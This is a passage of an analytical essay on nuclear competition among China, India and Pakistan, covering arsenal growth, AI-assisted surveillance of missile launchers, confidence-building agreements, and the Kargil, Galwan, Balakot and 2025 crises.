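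The canisters may matter more in the long run. India first fired the Agni-V from a sealed canister in 2015. A canister lets the crew launch the missile from a truck within minutes. Opening it in the field to insert a warhead would lose that advantage, so it makes sense to mate the warhead before sealing the canister. Kristensen and Korda treat canisters, along with the submarine patrols, as signs that India could be shifting towards mating some warheads in peacetime. But canisters also protect missiles from dust and heat, make them last longer and make them easier to transport, so their use does not prove that India's government has decided to keep warheads mated.

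Tellis wrote in 2022 that the need to deter China and Pakistan entirely explained India's slow nuclear expansion, and that India's strong conventional forces let it stay conservative. Growth of ten warheads a year fits that description. If India had been convinced that China would soon be able to disarm it, it would probably have expanded faster, unless it lacked the plutonium.

### Pakistan's unchanged stockpile

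Pakistan is the hardest case for the claim that believing a disarming strike is possible leads a state to build more warheads or put them on launchers. It has more reason than China or India to fear such a strike, and in May 2025 India bombed Pakistani air and missile bases that SIPRI thinks have nuclear missions. Eight months later, SIPRI had not raised its estimate of Pakistan's stockpile and still thought that none of the warheads were on launchers.

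Outsiders might not notice a change, because Pakistan could have moved warheads closer to their missiles or rewritten its dispersal orders without doing anything that satellites could photograph. Eight months is also a short time to build a weapon. But the fighting may have reassured Pakistan's generals that India could hit nuclear-related bases without trying to disarm Pakistan.

In Pakistan's clearest response, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced an Army Rocket Force Command in August 2025, which officials said would handle missiles for conventional war. If Pakistan can answer Indian missile strikes with its own conventional missiles, it has less need to threaten nuclear use early. But the new force will put more missile trucks on the road, and some will look like nuclear launchers from above. Indian software trained to find one kind could easily mislabel the other. Pakistan might even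 benefit from that confusion because the extra trucks would work as decoys, but it could also lead India to attack nuclear launchers by mistake.

Pakistan's missile development also suggests that it worries about being unable to retaliate. The Ababeel can reportedly carry several warheads aimed at different targets, which would help a small surviving force get through India's missile defences. The programme has not been urgent, however. Kristensen and Korda count only a few successful tests, with a gap of more than six years between two of them, and mention unconfirmed reports of a failure in August 2025.

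Pakistan may be building its new weapons with countries other than India in mind. Tellis noted that concern about the United States had begun to appear in Pakistan's calculations. In September 2025 Pakistan signed a defence pact with Saudi Arabia, and its defence minister suggested that Pakistan's nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis, although he also reportedly said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar". Such a commitment could give Pakistan a reason to build more warheads even if India did nothing.

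### From Washington to Islamabad

Strategists often describe these reactions as a chain. The United States improves its sensors, accurate warheads and missile defences, and China responds with more warheads, silos and a warning system. India responds to China with longer-range missiles and submarines, and Pakistan responds to India. Tellis accepts this account but says India's efforts give Pakistan "further—but not exclusive" reason to expand.

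SIPRI's estimates, which go back many years, allow a rough test.

| Warheads | January 2020 | January 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 320 | 620 | 300 |
| India | 150 | 190 | 40 |
| Pakistan | 160 | 170 | 10 |

Each link is much weaker than the one before it. If India's arsenal had grown at the same rate as China's, it would now have about 290 warheads. Some of the changes in the estimates reflect new information, and warhead counts don't measure improvements such as longer range or faster launch. Still, if every American improvement had forced an equal response all the way down to Pakistan, the estimated Indian and Pakistani arsenals would have grown more than they have.

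Some events also happened in the wrong order to fit a chain of reactions from one state to the next. Pakistan first tested the Ababeel in 2017, seven years before India's first test of an Agni-V with several warheads, so it cannot have been copying India. It was more likely responding to India's plans for missile defence. The first detailed public claims about Indian AI targeting date from October 2025, but China had started its silo fields by 2021, and India's canisters and submarines are older still. Fear of AI-enabled surveillance therefore did not start these changes, though it gives planners another reason to continue them.

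Tellis observed that in both the China–India and India–Pakistan rivalries, the weaker state worries much more about its rival than the stronger state does. China and India therefore each have little reason to consider how their preparations look to their weaker rival.

Fear of a disarming strike can also spread because India uses the same satellites to watch both rivals. Rajeev (2025) argues in *India-China Outer Space Competition* that China has far more ways of attacking satellites than India does, and that the growing gap will harm stability between them, particularly in a crisis. If China jammed or disabled India's two working EOS radar satellites, India could no longer see Pakistani or Chinese launchers through cloud, and would have to judge what both countries were doing from much poorer information.

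### Chinese intelligence and Pakistan

China also aids Pakistan's forces directly. By Tellis's account, it gave Pakistan nuclear weapon designs, technology and weapon-grade material before Pakistan acquired an embryonic weapon in 1987. It supplied 80 per cent of Pakistan's major arms imports between 2021 and 2025, according to SIPRI data in The New Indian Express' *China says reports of satellite activity during Pahalgam terror attack are 'ill-motivated'* (2026). Indian officers say China also gave Pakistan live intelligence in May 2025.

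The best-known claim came from Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, deputy chief of India's army staff, who said in July 2025 that Pakistan had "live updates of our important vectors from China", meaning the aircraft, missiles and other weapons that would deliver an attack. Business Standard's *Why China's space link with Pakistan matters to India* (2026) repeats the remark. Singh also described a call between the operations chiefs of the Indian and Pakistani armies, in which the Pakistani side said it knew a particular Indian weapon was ready to fire and asked India to pull it back.

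If the call went as Singh described, Pakistan had good information, but it could have come from spies, drones or intercepted signals. Singh inferred that it came from China, which is more plausible because Pakistan had launched only two of its six new satellites by May 2025, too few for anything close to live coverage. China had hundreds of satellites, and an officer could reasonably call their frequent pictures "live" without meaning continuous coverage.

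Other statements add little evidence. Ashok Kumar, who heads a think tank affiliated with India's defence ministry, said that China had adjusted its satellite coverage and helped Pakistan reorganise its radars. *India Accuses China of Providing Satellite and Air Defense Support to Pakistan*, published by India's World, notes that India's government had not officially confirmed this. In November 2026 a US congressional commission on China reported that Indian officials had said China could have provided real-time information, but it did not confirm the claim. Narang (2025), an Indian brigadier and not the co-author of *India's Counterforce Temptations*, went much further, alleging "full Chinese assistance" in the terrorist attack that started the crisis. No public evidence supports that allegation.

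China and Pakistan have given mixed answers about whether China helped Pakistan. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied that it had shared satellite data, according to Business Standard. Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, called claims of outside support "factually incorrect" in July 2025, but its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, had told Arab News that it was normal for the two countries to share intelligence about a common threat. In May 2026 Chinese state television broadcast an interview with Zhang Heng, an engineer at a Chinese fighter-design institute, who described giving Pakistan on-site technical support during the fighting. His account is the firmest evidence of Chinese help because it comes from the Chinese side, but he described support for equipment and did not mention satellites.

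An analysis by Digantara, an Indian company that tracks objects in space, found that Chinese satellites made unusual manoeuvres between 15 and 30 April 2025. ThePrint published the analysis in November 2026. The manoeuvres gave the satellites more chances to photograph the area around Pahalgam in Kashmir, where gunmen killed 26 people on 22 April. *Pahalgam Terror Attack* (Sam, 2026) was among the articles that reported in their headlines that the satellites had doubled their passes over Kashmir days before the killings, but it adds that the findings do not establish Chinese involvement. A Chinese spokesman called the allegation a "fabrication".

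Digantara's orbital data could be correct even if China did not know about the 22 April attack. Operators regularly adjust the orbits of surveillance satellites, and in a fleet as large as China's, some probably move in any given fortnight. A satellite that passes over Kashmir more often also passes more often over other places along the same track, including parts of western China. After the attack, any government with satellites would have wanted a closer look at Kashmir. Only the manoeuvres in the week before the attack need another explanation, and comparing them with manoeuvres in the same week of other years would help show how unusual they were.

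Digantara also reported that Chinese satellites had watched military sites in Gujarat, in western India, during the fighting. India Blooms' *Chinese satellites made unusual Pahalgam passes before 2025 terror attack* (2026) describes this as tracking. Dainik Jagran, a Hindi newspaper, gives the dates as 10 and 11 May and names three satellites, including a Yaogan. The ceasefire took effect on 10 May, so the pictures would have come too late for most of the fighting. China may have wanted them for itself, to see an Indian military on alert.

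### How borrowed data could mislead

A country that relies on a partner's intelligence cannot easily check it. Suppose a Chinese analyst's software labels an Indian convoy as Agni launchers with 60 per cent confidence. By the time a liaison officer passes this to Pakistan's army headquarters in Rawalpindi, the message may be only that Agni launchers are moving. Pakistan would not see the image, the confidence score or the other possible identifications. If the message took an hour to arrive, the convoy would have left the reported position. China might also choose what to pass on, holding back a frightening image to calm Pakistan or sending it to stiffen Pakistan's resolve.

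Data shared by China could also spread a crisis between China and India to Pakistan. If tension rose on the Himalayan border, India might disperse its longer-range missiles to protect them from China. Chinese satellites would photograph them leaving, and if China told Pakistan, Pakistani commanders could mistake this precaution against China for the start of an attack on Pakistan. They might then disperse their own launchers, which would alarm India on a second front.

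India's uncertainty is different, since it does not know how much Pakistan can see. If Indian commanders assume that every Chinese satellite supplies Pakistan with intelligence, they could mistake a routine change of orbit for preparation for a Pakistani strike. They might want to jam the satellite, but doing so would mean attacking China's military systems in a war with Pakistan.

Shared intelligence might also prevent mistakes. In Singh's story, Pakistan used what it knew to ask India to stand a weapon down instead of trying to destroy it. Without Chinese help, Pakistan might have imagined that far more Indian weapons were ready to fire. The effect therefore depends heavily on how accurate the data is and on whether Pakistan contacts India before acting on it.

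### What the three have agreed

India and Pakistan have more nuclear agreements than their hostility would suggest. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, including reactors and enrichment plants, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. Neither side has publicly accused the other of breaking the agreement. In 2005 they agreed to give at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, and in 2007 they agreed to tell each other about accidents involving nuclear weapons. Their armies' operations chiefs also have a hotline.

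An accident in 2022 exposed gaps in the agreements between India and Pakistan. On 9 March, India mistakenly fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. The launch fell outside both the 2005 agreement, which covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and the 2007 agreement, which covers accidents with nuclear weapons. India acknowledged the launch only two days later, although the hotline was available throughout. Pakistan did not retaliate, but during a war it would have had little reason to believe the launch was an accident.

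China and India have agreements about their border but none about nuclear weapons. Their 1993 and 1996 agreements commit them to keep the peace along the disputed line, and the 1996 agreement bars them from opening fire within two kilometres of it. Border commanders have hotlines, and the foreign ministers agreed in 2021 to set up another. Both countries already pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, so a joint statement of that pledge would require little of them, though it would leave open how China would respond to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces.

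The first obstacle to three-way talks is status. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, which includes China but excludes India, which first tested in 1974. China has avoided nuclear talks with India that would imply recognition, and in 1998 it voted for a United Nations resolution urging India and Pakistan to end their weapons programmes. It is reluctant to negotiate even with the United States. According to a draft Pentagon report described in Taipei Times (2025), Beijing has "no appetite" for arms control. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) reports that Chinese officials want to steady the political relationship with Washington before taking on nuclear issues.

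The sizes of the three arsenals are a further obstacle to limits. Pakistan wants any limit to apply only to itself and India, and proposed a mutual "restraint regime" in 1998. India replies that it also has to deter China. If all three accepted the same ceiling, China would have to give up hundreds of warheads. If they froze their arsenals at present levels, India would have to accept permanent inferiority to China and near-equality with Pakistan, neither of which it wants.

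More modest proposals try to reduce misunderstanding. Besides Khan's hotline for drone incidents, analysts have suggested extending the 1988 lists to nuclear command posts, warhead stores and warning radars, so that armies planning conventional campaigns would know what to avoid. Such a rule might have kept some Indian weapons away from bases with nuclear missions in May 2025. But Pakistan will not give India the coordinates of its warhead stores, which India would need for a disarming strike. And if Pakistan listed an airbase because some of its aircraft had a nuclear role, India would also be promising not to bomb the conventional fighters at that base.

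India and Pakistan could start with sites that each already knows the other has found, such as large headquarters and fixed radars, and Pakistan could keep nuclear-capable aircraft at one or two bases used for nothing else. India would then have to trust that Pakistan had not moved its best fighters there. An easier first step would be to extend the 2007 agreement to cover any missile that crosses the border by mistake, and to require a telephone call within minutes.

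None of these measures includes China. If India moved missiles because of tension in the Himalayas, it could tell Pakistan's army over the hotline that they were not meant for Pakistan. But if Pakistan's alarm came from a Chinese analyst who had misread an image, India has no nuclear hotline to China for correcting the mistake.

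## Do nuclear weapons make small wars more likely? Kargil in 1999 and Ladakh in 2020

In the spring of 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain ridges near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of Kashmir. India fought until July to retake them. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand in Ladakh, further east in the same mountains, and at least 24 of them died. No one used nuclear weapons in either fight, but scholars disagree about whether having them makes such fights more likely. If it does, AI that exposes hidden forces could change how often small wars start as well as how they end.

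### The paradox and its rival

Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, credit the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart with a clear statement of the stability–instability paradox in 1956. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote the best-known version in a 1965 essay, which Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) quote in *No paradox here?*: "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance".

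Snyder was thinking of Europe. The United States had threatened to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons, but the threat became harder to believe once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return. The Soviet army, which most Western analysts thought stronger than NATO's, might then seize territory without fear of a nuclear war. The United States therefore kept troops and tactical nuclear weapons in Europe so that an invasion would involve American forces from the start. Robert Jervis, who developed the argument in the 1980s, doubted that the danger was so great, because an attacker could never be sure a war would stay under control.

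Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, argues that South Asia reverses the European situation. Pakistan wants to change the border but has the weaker army. If nuclear war were impossible, Pakistan would have to expect India to answer a raid with an invasion, and to win. Pakistan can risk a raid only because a full-scale war might turn nuclear. That possibility discourages India from starting a full-scale war, and it brings in worried foreign governments that might mediate over Kashmir. In Kapur's account, the danger has to be moderate, because Pakistan would not dare to launch a raid that was likely to cause a nuclear war at once.

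Writers often blend the two accounts. In *Can Full Spectrum Deterrence Keep Up The Strategic Equilibrium* (The Friday Times, 2026), the Pakistani analyst Asma Shakir Khawaja credits Snyder and Jervis with the idea that secure second-strike forces permit limited wars. But Khawaja also says Pakistan's doctrine denies India the room for a full-scale conventional war, which works only if India thinks such a war could turn nuclear.

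### If AI made the second strike less certain

Kroenig and Trager turned Snyder's argument into a simple game. A state that is unhappy with how it and a rival have divided some territory decides whether to start a conventional war. If it does, each side chooses whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. The war stays conventional only if both sides prefer that to striking first, and both know this beforehand. If either side would be tempted to strike, the war doesn't start.

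The table below applies their formula to invented numbers. The unhappy state holds 40 per cent of the territory and has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it in a conventional war. Each side's cost of fighting that war is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to the full value of the territory. The left-hand column gives the rival's chance of winning a nuclear war by striking first, which would rise if AI made the unhappy state's weapons easier to find. The unhappy state's chance of winning by striking first stays at 60 per cent.

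| Rival's chance of winning by striking first | Chance of conventional war if retaliation costs twice the territory's value | Chance of conventional war if it costs 100 times the territory's value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 20% |
| 70% | 6% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 99% | 0% | 8% |

In the middle column, each gain in the rival's ability to disarm the unhappy state makes a conventional war less likely. In the right-hand column, the likelihood of war stays the same until the rival's chance of disarming the unhappy state passes about 98 per cent, because below that level a first strike would be irrational and both sides know it. The right-hand column is closer to the choice between India and Pakistan, since losing Delhi or Lahore would be far worse than losing a few ridges. On these assumptions, moderate improvements in surveillance would leave the number of small wars about the same,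 unless leaders believed the improvements were much greater than they were.

If AI did make leaders doubt their second strike that much, Snyder's argument implies fewer small wars, but each would be more likely to turn nuclear. Suppose the number of small wars in a generation fell from ten to four, while the chance of each one turning nuclear rose from one in 1,000 to one in 50. The chance of at least one nuclear war would rise from about 1 per cent to about 8 per cent.

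In Kapur's account, the result depends on whose forces look vulnerable. Before invading Pakistan, India would have to consider both the chance that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons and the damage they could do. If the chance is 10 per cent and the damage is 100 on an invented scale, India's expected loss is 10. If Indian targeting improved enough to halve the damage and nothing else changed, the expected loss would fall to 5. India would then be freer to answer a raid with an invasion, and Pakistan would have to be more careful about raiding.

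Pakistan would probably respond, however. SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), whose contributors include Indians and Pakistanis, predicted that doubts about second-strike forces would encourage more aggressive nuclear postures. If Pakistan mated its warheads early and let field commanders launch, the chance of nuclear use might rise to 30 per cent. India's expected loss would then be 15 even though its targeting had improved, and Pakistan could raid with less fear of an invasion. Both countries would be in more danger if a raid grew into a full-scale war.

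India's own forces are more exposed to China, which has the satellites to look for them. China has the stronger army, so it does not need the risk of nuclear war to deter Indian retaliation. Better Chinese surveillance would matter in a border dispute mainly if India's leaders thought China could follow a conventional attack with a disarming strike.

### What the statistics show

Statistical tests have not settled whether nuclear weapons prevent major wars but make smaller ones more likely. The main support for this idea comes from Rauchhaus (2009), *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, which compared pairs of countries across the world. Pairs in which both had nuclear weapons were less likely to fight a major war but took more risks in smaller disputes. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used different methods, including a control for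 earlier conflict, and found no significant difference in either major war or smaller conflicts. They found more low-level conflict in pairs with only one nuclear state, but a reanalysis of their data, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, concluded that this result was less robust than they had claimed.

Kroenig and Trager came closest to testing whether insecure forces prevent small wars, because they compared nuclear pairs with one another. Their 624 observations each covered one pair in one year between 1950 and 1992. Pairs with a stable nuclear balance had a military dispute (anything from a threat to a war) in 10 per cent of the years, compared with 4 per cent for unstable pairs. After allowing for trade, distance and other factors, they estimated that the yearly chance of a dispute was about 950 per cent higher for stable pairs, but this was a rise from only 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, and the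 margins of error overlapped.

Their measure is also of little use for studying surveillance. In the main test, they called a pair of states stable if each had missiles, bombers or missile submarines that could reach the other, but they did not measure whether either side could find those weapons. Their data end seven years before Kargil.

Bailo and Goldsmith thought it was misleading to compare nuclear rivals with every other pair of countries, since most pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about. They built an artificial comparison for each nuclear pair by blending other pairs with a similar history of conflict. The blend for India and Pakistan was 57 per cent Egypt and Israel and 32 per cent Greece and Turkey, with small shares of two Latin American pairs. After 1990, when by their count Pakistan became nuclear-armed, conflict between India and Pakistan rose well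 above the blend. Conflict between China and India after 1988 stayed close to its blend, near zero, and conflict between North Korea and the United States fell below its blend. The paradox therefore fitted only one of the three cases, India and Pakistan, which had helped to make the theory popular.

Even the result for India and Pakistan has another possible explanation. An uprising in Indian Kashmir began in the late 1980s, after decades of misrule that included rigged elections, so conflict might have increased even without nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith also gave every war with at least 1,000 deaths the same top score for fatalities, so Kargil counts the same as the 1971 war, which killed many thousands. Their scale therefore cannot show whether nuclear weapons kept the clashes small, though it can show that India and Pakistan clashed more often after 1990.

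### The crossing at Kargil

In February 1999 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, signed a declaration in Lahore that committed them to preventing both nuclear and conventional conflict. At about the same time, Pakistani troops were crossing the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries. According to Kapur, they took a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a front of 150 kilometres, much of it on ridges that India left empty in winter. From there they could fire on the road that supplied Indian forces further north.

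India learned of the incursion in early May, when local shepherds reported strangers on the heights. Patrols sent to investigate came under fire. Most of the intruders were soldiers of Pakistan's Northern Light Infantry, but Indian commanders at first thought they faced a small band of militants, and Pakistan insisted throughout the fighting that only Kashmiri fighters had crossed.

India began air strikes on 26 May, but the government ordered its forces not to cross the Line of Control. Indian infantry therefore had to climb towards machine guns at heights mostly above 15,000 feet, when an attack elsewhere on the border might have been much easier. India raised its force in the sector from fewer than ten infantry battalions in May to more than 50 by late July. It also moved ships from its eastern fleet to the Arabian Sea, where they could threaten to blockade Karachi.

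At the end of May Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, said that Pakistan would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal to defend its territory. What Pakistan did with its nuclear weapons is still disputed. Bruce Riedel, then a White House official, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs that Pakistan was preparing them for possible deployment, and that President Bill Clinton confronted Sharif about it in Washington on 4 July. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, denied this in a 2006 memoir and said Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational. Riedel was describing an American diplomatic success, Musharraf was defending an operation he had ordered, and neither published evidence that would settle the matter. Indian press accounts say that India also readied some of its weapons.

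Clinton pressed Sharif to withdraw, and Sharif agreed at the same meeting. In return Clinton offered only to take a "personal interest" in Indian and Pakistani efforts to settle the Kashmir dispute. By then India had recaptured several important peaks. The fighting ended in late July, after more than 1,000 deaths. Pakistan was diplomatically isolated, and in October its army overthrew Sharif. In *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments*, Yusuf calls Kargil the first crisis between two regional nuclear powers. The Arms Control Association notes that India and Pakistan have usually needed outside help, mostly American, to end their crises.

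### Did nuclear weapons permit the war or contain it?

Some evidence that nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan comes from Pakistani officials. Jalil Jilani, who handled South Asia in the foreign ministry, told Kapur in 2004 that Pakistan had felt "much less threatened" since its nuclear tests, and that there had been limits to what India could do at Kargil. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, told Kapur that senior army officers had been convinced that Pakistan's nuclear deterrent prevented India from resorting to conventional war.

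The Kargil Review Committee, which the Indian government set up to investigate the war, reached a similar view. It asked whether the 1998 tests had ruled out a major conventional war and answered "Possibly not; but only up to a given threshold", adding that Pakistan had exploited this margin. Clary and Narang point out that the committee also cited intelligence analysis from the early 1990s that had predicted such behaviour.

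Bailo and Goldsmith object that Bhutto was not in power in 1999, and that a leader who says nuclear weapons deter an enemy is not saying that they make her own side bolder. The second objection is weaker against Bhutto's fuller account to Kapur, in which she said nuclear deterrence may have led to the idea of backing a low-scale uprising in Kashmir. But she was describing the thinking of 1989 in an interview fifteen years later. Nuclear weapons may have made Kargil look safer, but Pakistan's army already had a motive, since Pakistan had sent forces into Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, when it had no nuclear weapons.

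The case that nuclear weapons contained the Kargil war rests on India's restraint. In 1965 India responded to an attack on Kashmir by widening the war to other parts of the border. In 1999 it did not, even though many people died because its forces stayed behind the Line of Control. In *Restraining Kargil*, Gerchicoff (2013) argues that nuclear caution best explains why a full-scale war did not follow. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly agrees, reasoning that a government facing an election and an angry public would not have held back just to please foreign opinion.

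The testimony of General V.P. Malik, India's army chief during the war, can support either side. In 2005 Kapur cited an interview with Malik as evidence that fear of a nuclear response at least partly explained India's caution. In a later article, which Bailo and Goldsmith quote, Kapur cited Malik as saying that India stayed behind the line mainly because it wanted international support. Both motives could have been real, and nobody can measure how much each mattered from participants' recollections.

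Nuclear weapons may well have made Pakistan readier to start the war and India less willing to widen it. India was also fortunate that its aim was limited. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that conventional coercion between nuclear states should rarely work, because a state has to win while staying below the level of force that might trigger a nuclear response. At Kargil, India could win by retaking its own ground, which did not threaten Pakistan's survival.

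The lesson that Indian leaders drew from Kargil fits Snyder's argument better than Kapur's. Snyder had in mind a stronger state that attacks because it expects the war to stay small. Malik told Kapur that "Kargil showed the way", meaning that India too could fight a limited war without causing a nuclear one. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India massed about 500,000 troops along the border and threatened to attack, but it began to withdraw them in October 2002 without attacking. Kapur noted in 2005 that India's growing confidence had coincided with calmer relations. But India has since struck targets inside Pakistan, in 2019 and 2025.

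### What surveillance missed

The Kargil Review Committee found that the incursion had taken India's government, army and intelligence agencies completely by surprise. The army had flown helicopters over the area in winter, but they tended to take the same routes, and vibration made it hard for observers to see clearly. Men in white clothing could take cover when they heard one coming. The committee urged India to acquire drones and better satellites. It also found a critical gap in what the agencies knew about Pakistan's army, because they had failed to notice which battalions moved in and out of the area opposite Kargil during 1998.

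Agencies told Delhi of unusual activity across the line, but the committee found nobody who had foreseen that Pakistan would occupy the heights. Officials expected small groups of infiltrators and heavier shelling, so they interpreted the reports to fit.

AI software could not have done much with the pictures India had in 1999, when a tent four metres square would have filled about half a pixel. By 2018 the same tent would have covered about 38 pixels in a picture from India's best satellite. Software that compared each week's picture with the last could search the whole occupied strip, up to about 1,800 square kilometres, for tents, new paths and tracks in the snow. Radar satellites could take pictures through winter cloud, although steep mountains hide some slopes from them. AI might also have helped with the missing battalions, by detecting when a unit's radios began transmitting from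 a new place. The 26 years of emissions records that General Sahni described in 2025 go back to about the time of Kargil.

With today's sensors and software, India would probably have found the posts weeks or months earlier, when they had fewer men and supplies. Pakistan's generals, expecting this, might not have tried to set them up. But AI would not have removed their reasons to put pressure on India in Kashmir, or their belief that India would not dare to widen the war. They could have sent more militants in small groups, which are much harder to spot by satellite than a chain of mountain posts.

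Analysts would also have had to believe the software. One who was sure that nobody would hold those ridges in winter could have dismissed an alert as a shepherd's hut or an Indian patrol. Some of the most revealing intelligence of the war came from phone calls. In June 1999 India released recordings in which Musharraf, who was visiting Beijing, discussed the operation with a senior general in Pakistan. The recordings linked the army's leaders to an operation that Pakistan had blamed on militants, which a picture of men in tents could not have done.

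### Ladakh: seen but misjudged

In the spring of 2020 Chinese units were training on the Tibetan plateau, as they did in most years. India reportedly saw them, and Indian officers have said they knew about the exercise, but they did not expect the troops to move up to the Line of Actual Control, the disputed line that separates Indian and Chinese forces. In April and May the Chinese troops moved up to the line and, at several places, blocked routes that Indian soldiers used for patrols. On 15 June, after weeks of scuffles and talks, the two sides fought in the Galwan valley. India lost 20 soldiers and China has acknowledged losing four. They were the first deaths in a clash on that border in 45 years.

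Sharper pictures alone would not have corrected the mistake. Suppose China holds ten ordinary exercises for each one that turns into a push to the border, and the two look identical until the trucks turn off the usual road. An Indian analyst who could count every truck would still have to put the chance of a push at one in eleven. To do better, the analyst would need to find a difference between the two, such as extra road-building equipment, larger stocks of ammunition or units that stay after the exercise should have ended.

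AI could search for such differences by comparing each exercise with those of earlier years. But ten or twenty past exercises are very few examples for training software, and hardly any of them ended in a push. Chinese commanders could also change the pattern on purpose. The software might then flag every exercise slightly larger than usual, and Indian officers would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

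India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said in December 2020 that Beijing had given India five different explanations for its deployment in Ladakh. Outside analysts still disagree about the reason. Some point to Indian road-building near the Line of Actual Control, others to India's 2019 decision to change the legal status of Kashmir and Ladakh, and others to a general Chinese wish to put pressure on India.

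India could protect itself against a repeat by moving troops forward whenever China held an exercise nearby, though this would cost money and raise tensions somewhat. If India did the same with missile launchers, it would have to disperse them almost every spring, and Pakistan would see them leave.

### Clubs instead of rifles

The soldiers at Galwan fought with fists, stones and clubs, some of them studded with nails. Neither side opened fire, as their 1996 agreement required, and neither government made a public nuclear threat. Both had pledged no first use, so a threat would have contradicted their stated policies, and the disputed ground was remote and almost empty.

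Snyder's argument fits Ladakh better than Kapur's does. Both countries had nuclear weapons, and China, which pushed forward, was the stronger one and had no need to use the risk of nuclear war as a shield. But nuclear weapons may have had little to do with the clash. China attacked India in 1962, two years before it tested a bomb. Bailo and Goldsmith suggest that the calm after 1988 held because neither country cared very much about the border. Their data end in 2010, and the 2020 clash, which killed two dozen soldiers, makes that explanation less convincing.

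The 2020 Ladakh clash gave neither government much reason to look for the other's nuclear weapons. Neither would have seriously feared a disarming strike unless the fighting had spread to air bases, missile brigades or radars far behind the border. That makes a small fight between China and India less likely to become a nuclear crisis than one between India and Pakistan, where Pakistan, the weaker side, relies on the threat of early nuclear use.

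The restraint at Galwan may not last. After the clash, India reportedly allowed its commanders to use firearms in exceptional circumstances. In September 2020 soldiers fired warning shots near Pangong lake, the first shots on that border since 1975. By the end of the year each side had tens of thousands of troops in the area, with tanks and artillery. The 1996 ban on opening fire near the line does not clearly cover a drone or a missile launched from further back.

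## Balakot in 2019 and the four days of May 2025

India and Pakistan have fought from the air twice since Kargil. In February 2019 Indian jets bombed one site in Pakistan, and the crisis ended within days. In May 2025 the two countries fired missiles and drones at dozens of places over four days. Both times they used precise weapons, and neither government wanted a nuclear war. These two crises are the closest we have to a test of whether accurate weapons and better information help leaders stop in time or rush them into mistakes.

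### From Pulwama to the captured pilot

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber attacked a convoy near Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and killed 40 paramilitary police. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. Before dawn on 26 February, Indian Mirage jets dropped guided bombs on what India called the group's training camp near Balakot, a town in Pakistan itself, outside the part of Kashmir that Pakistan holds. Clary and Narang write in the Belfer Center's *India's New Nuclear Thinking* that no nuclear-armed state had used air power against another's territory before.

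Pakistan replied about 30 hours later. Its jets released bombs near Indian military positions in Kashmir, and Pakistan said they had deliberately aimed at open ground. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot, Abhinandan Varthaman. India said the pilot had first shot down a Pakistani F-16. Pakistan denied this, and American officials told a magazine that a count of Pakistan's F-16s had found none missing.

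During the same battle, an Indian air defence crew near Srinagar mistook an Indian Mi-17 helicopter for an enemy aircraft and shot it down, killing the six people on board and a civilian on the ground. India's air force chief admitted the "big mistake" only in October. This is the clearest known error of haste in either crisis, and a trained crew made it close to the helicopter's own base.

Sameer Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff (2026) write in *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* that India threatened missile strikes to get its captured pilot back, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi later said the same. Press reports in March said that India had threatened to fire at least six missiles and that Pakistan had promised to answer with three times as many. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, announced on 28 February that he would free the pilot, who crossed the border the next evening. Clary and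 Narang doubt that the fighting would have stopped after one round if Pakistan had not captured the pilot alive and returned him quickly.

Pakistan also sent a nuclear signal. Its military spokesman announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on the use of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and told reporters that they should know what that meant. India's navy said in March that it had deployed nuclear submarines during the crisis, but did not say what they carried.

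American, Saudi and Emirati officials passed messages between the two governments. Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state during the crisis, wrote in a 2023 memoir that his Indian counterpart believed Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike, and that American diplomats spent the night persuading each side that the other was not preparing one. Nobody has published evidence that Pakistan moved any weapons. If Pompeo's story is accurate, an Indian minister misread Pakistan and an outsider with better information corrected the mistake. But memoirs by former ministers tend to flatter their authors, and India has never confirmed Pompeo's account.

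### What the Indian bombs hit

India's foreign secretary said the bombs at Balakot had killed a very large number of militants, and the president of the ruling party put the figure at more than 250. Pakistan said the bombs had hit a wooded hillside and killed nobody. India said it had radar pictures of the damage but did not publish them, and Pakistan kept reporters away from the religious school on the hilltop for about six weeks.

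Commercial satellites could photograph the site without either government's permission. A 72-centimetre-resolution image that Planet Labs took on 4 March showed at least six of the school's buildings still standing. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at the Middlebury Institute in California, saw no sign of bomb damage in it.

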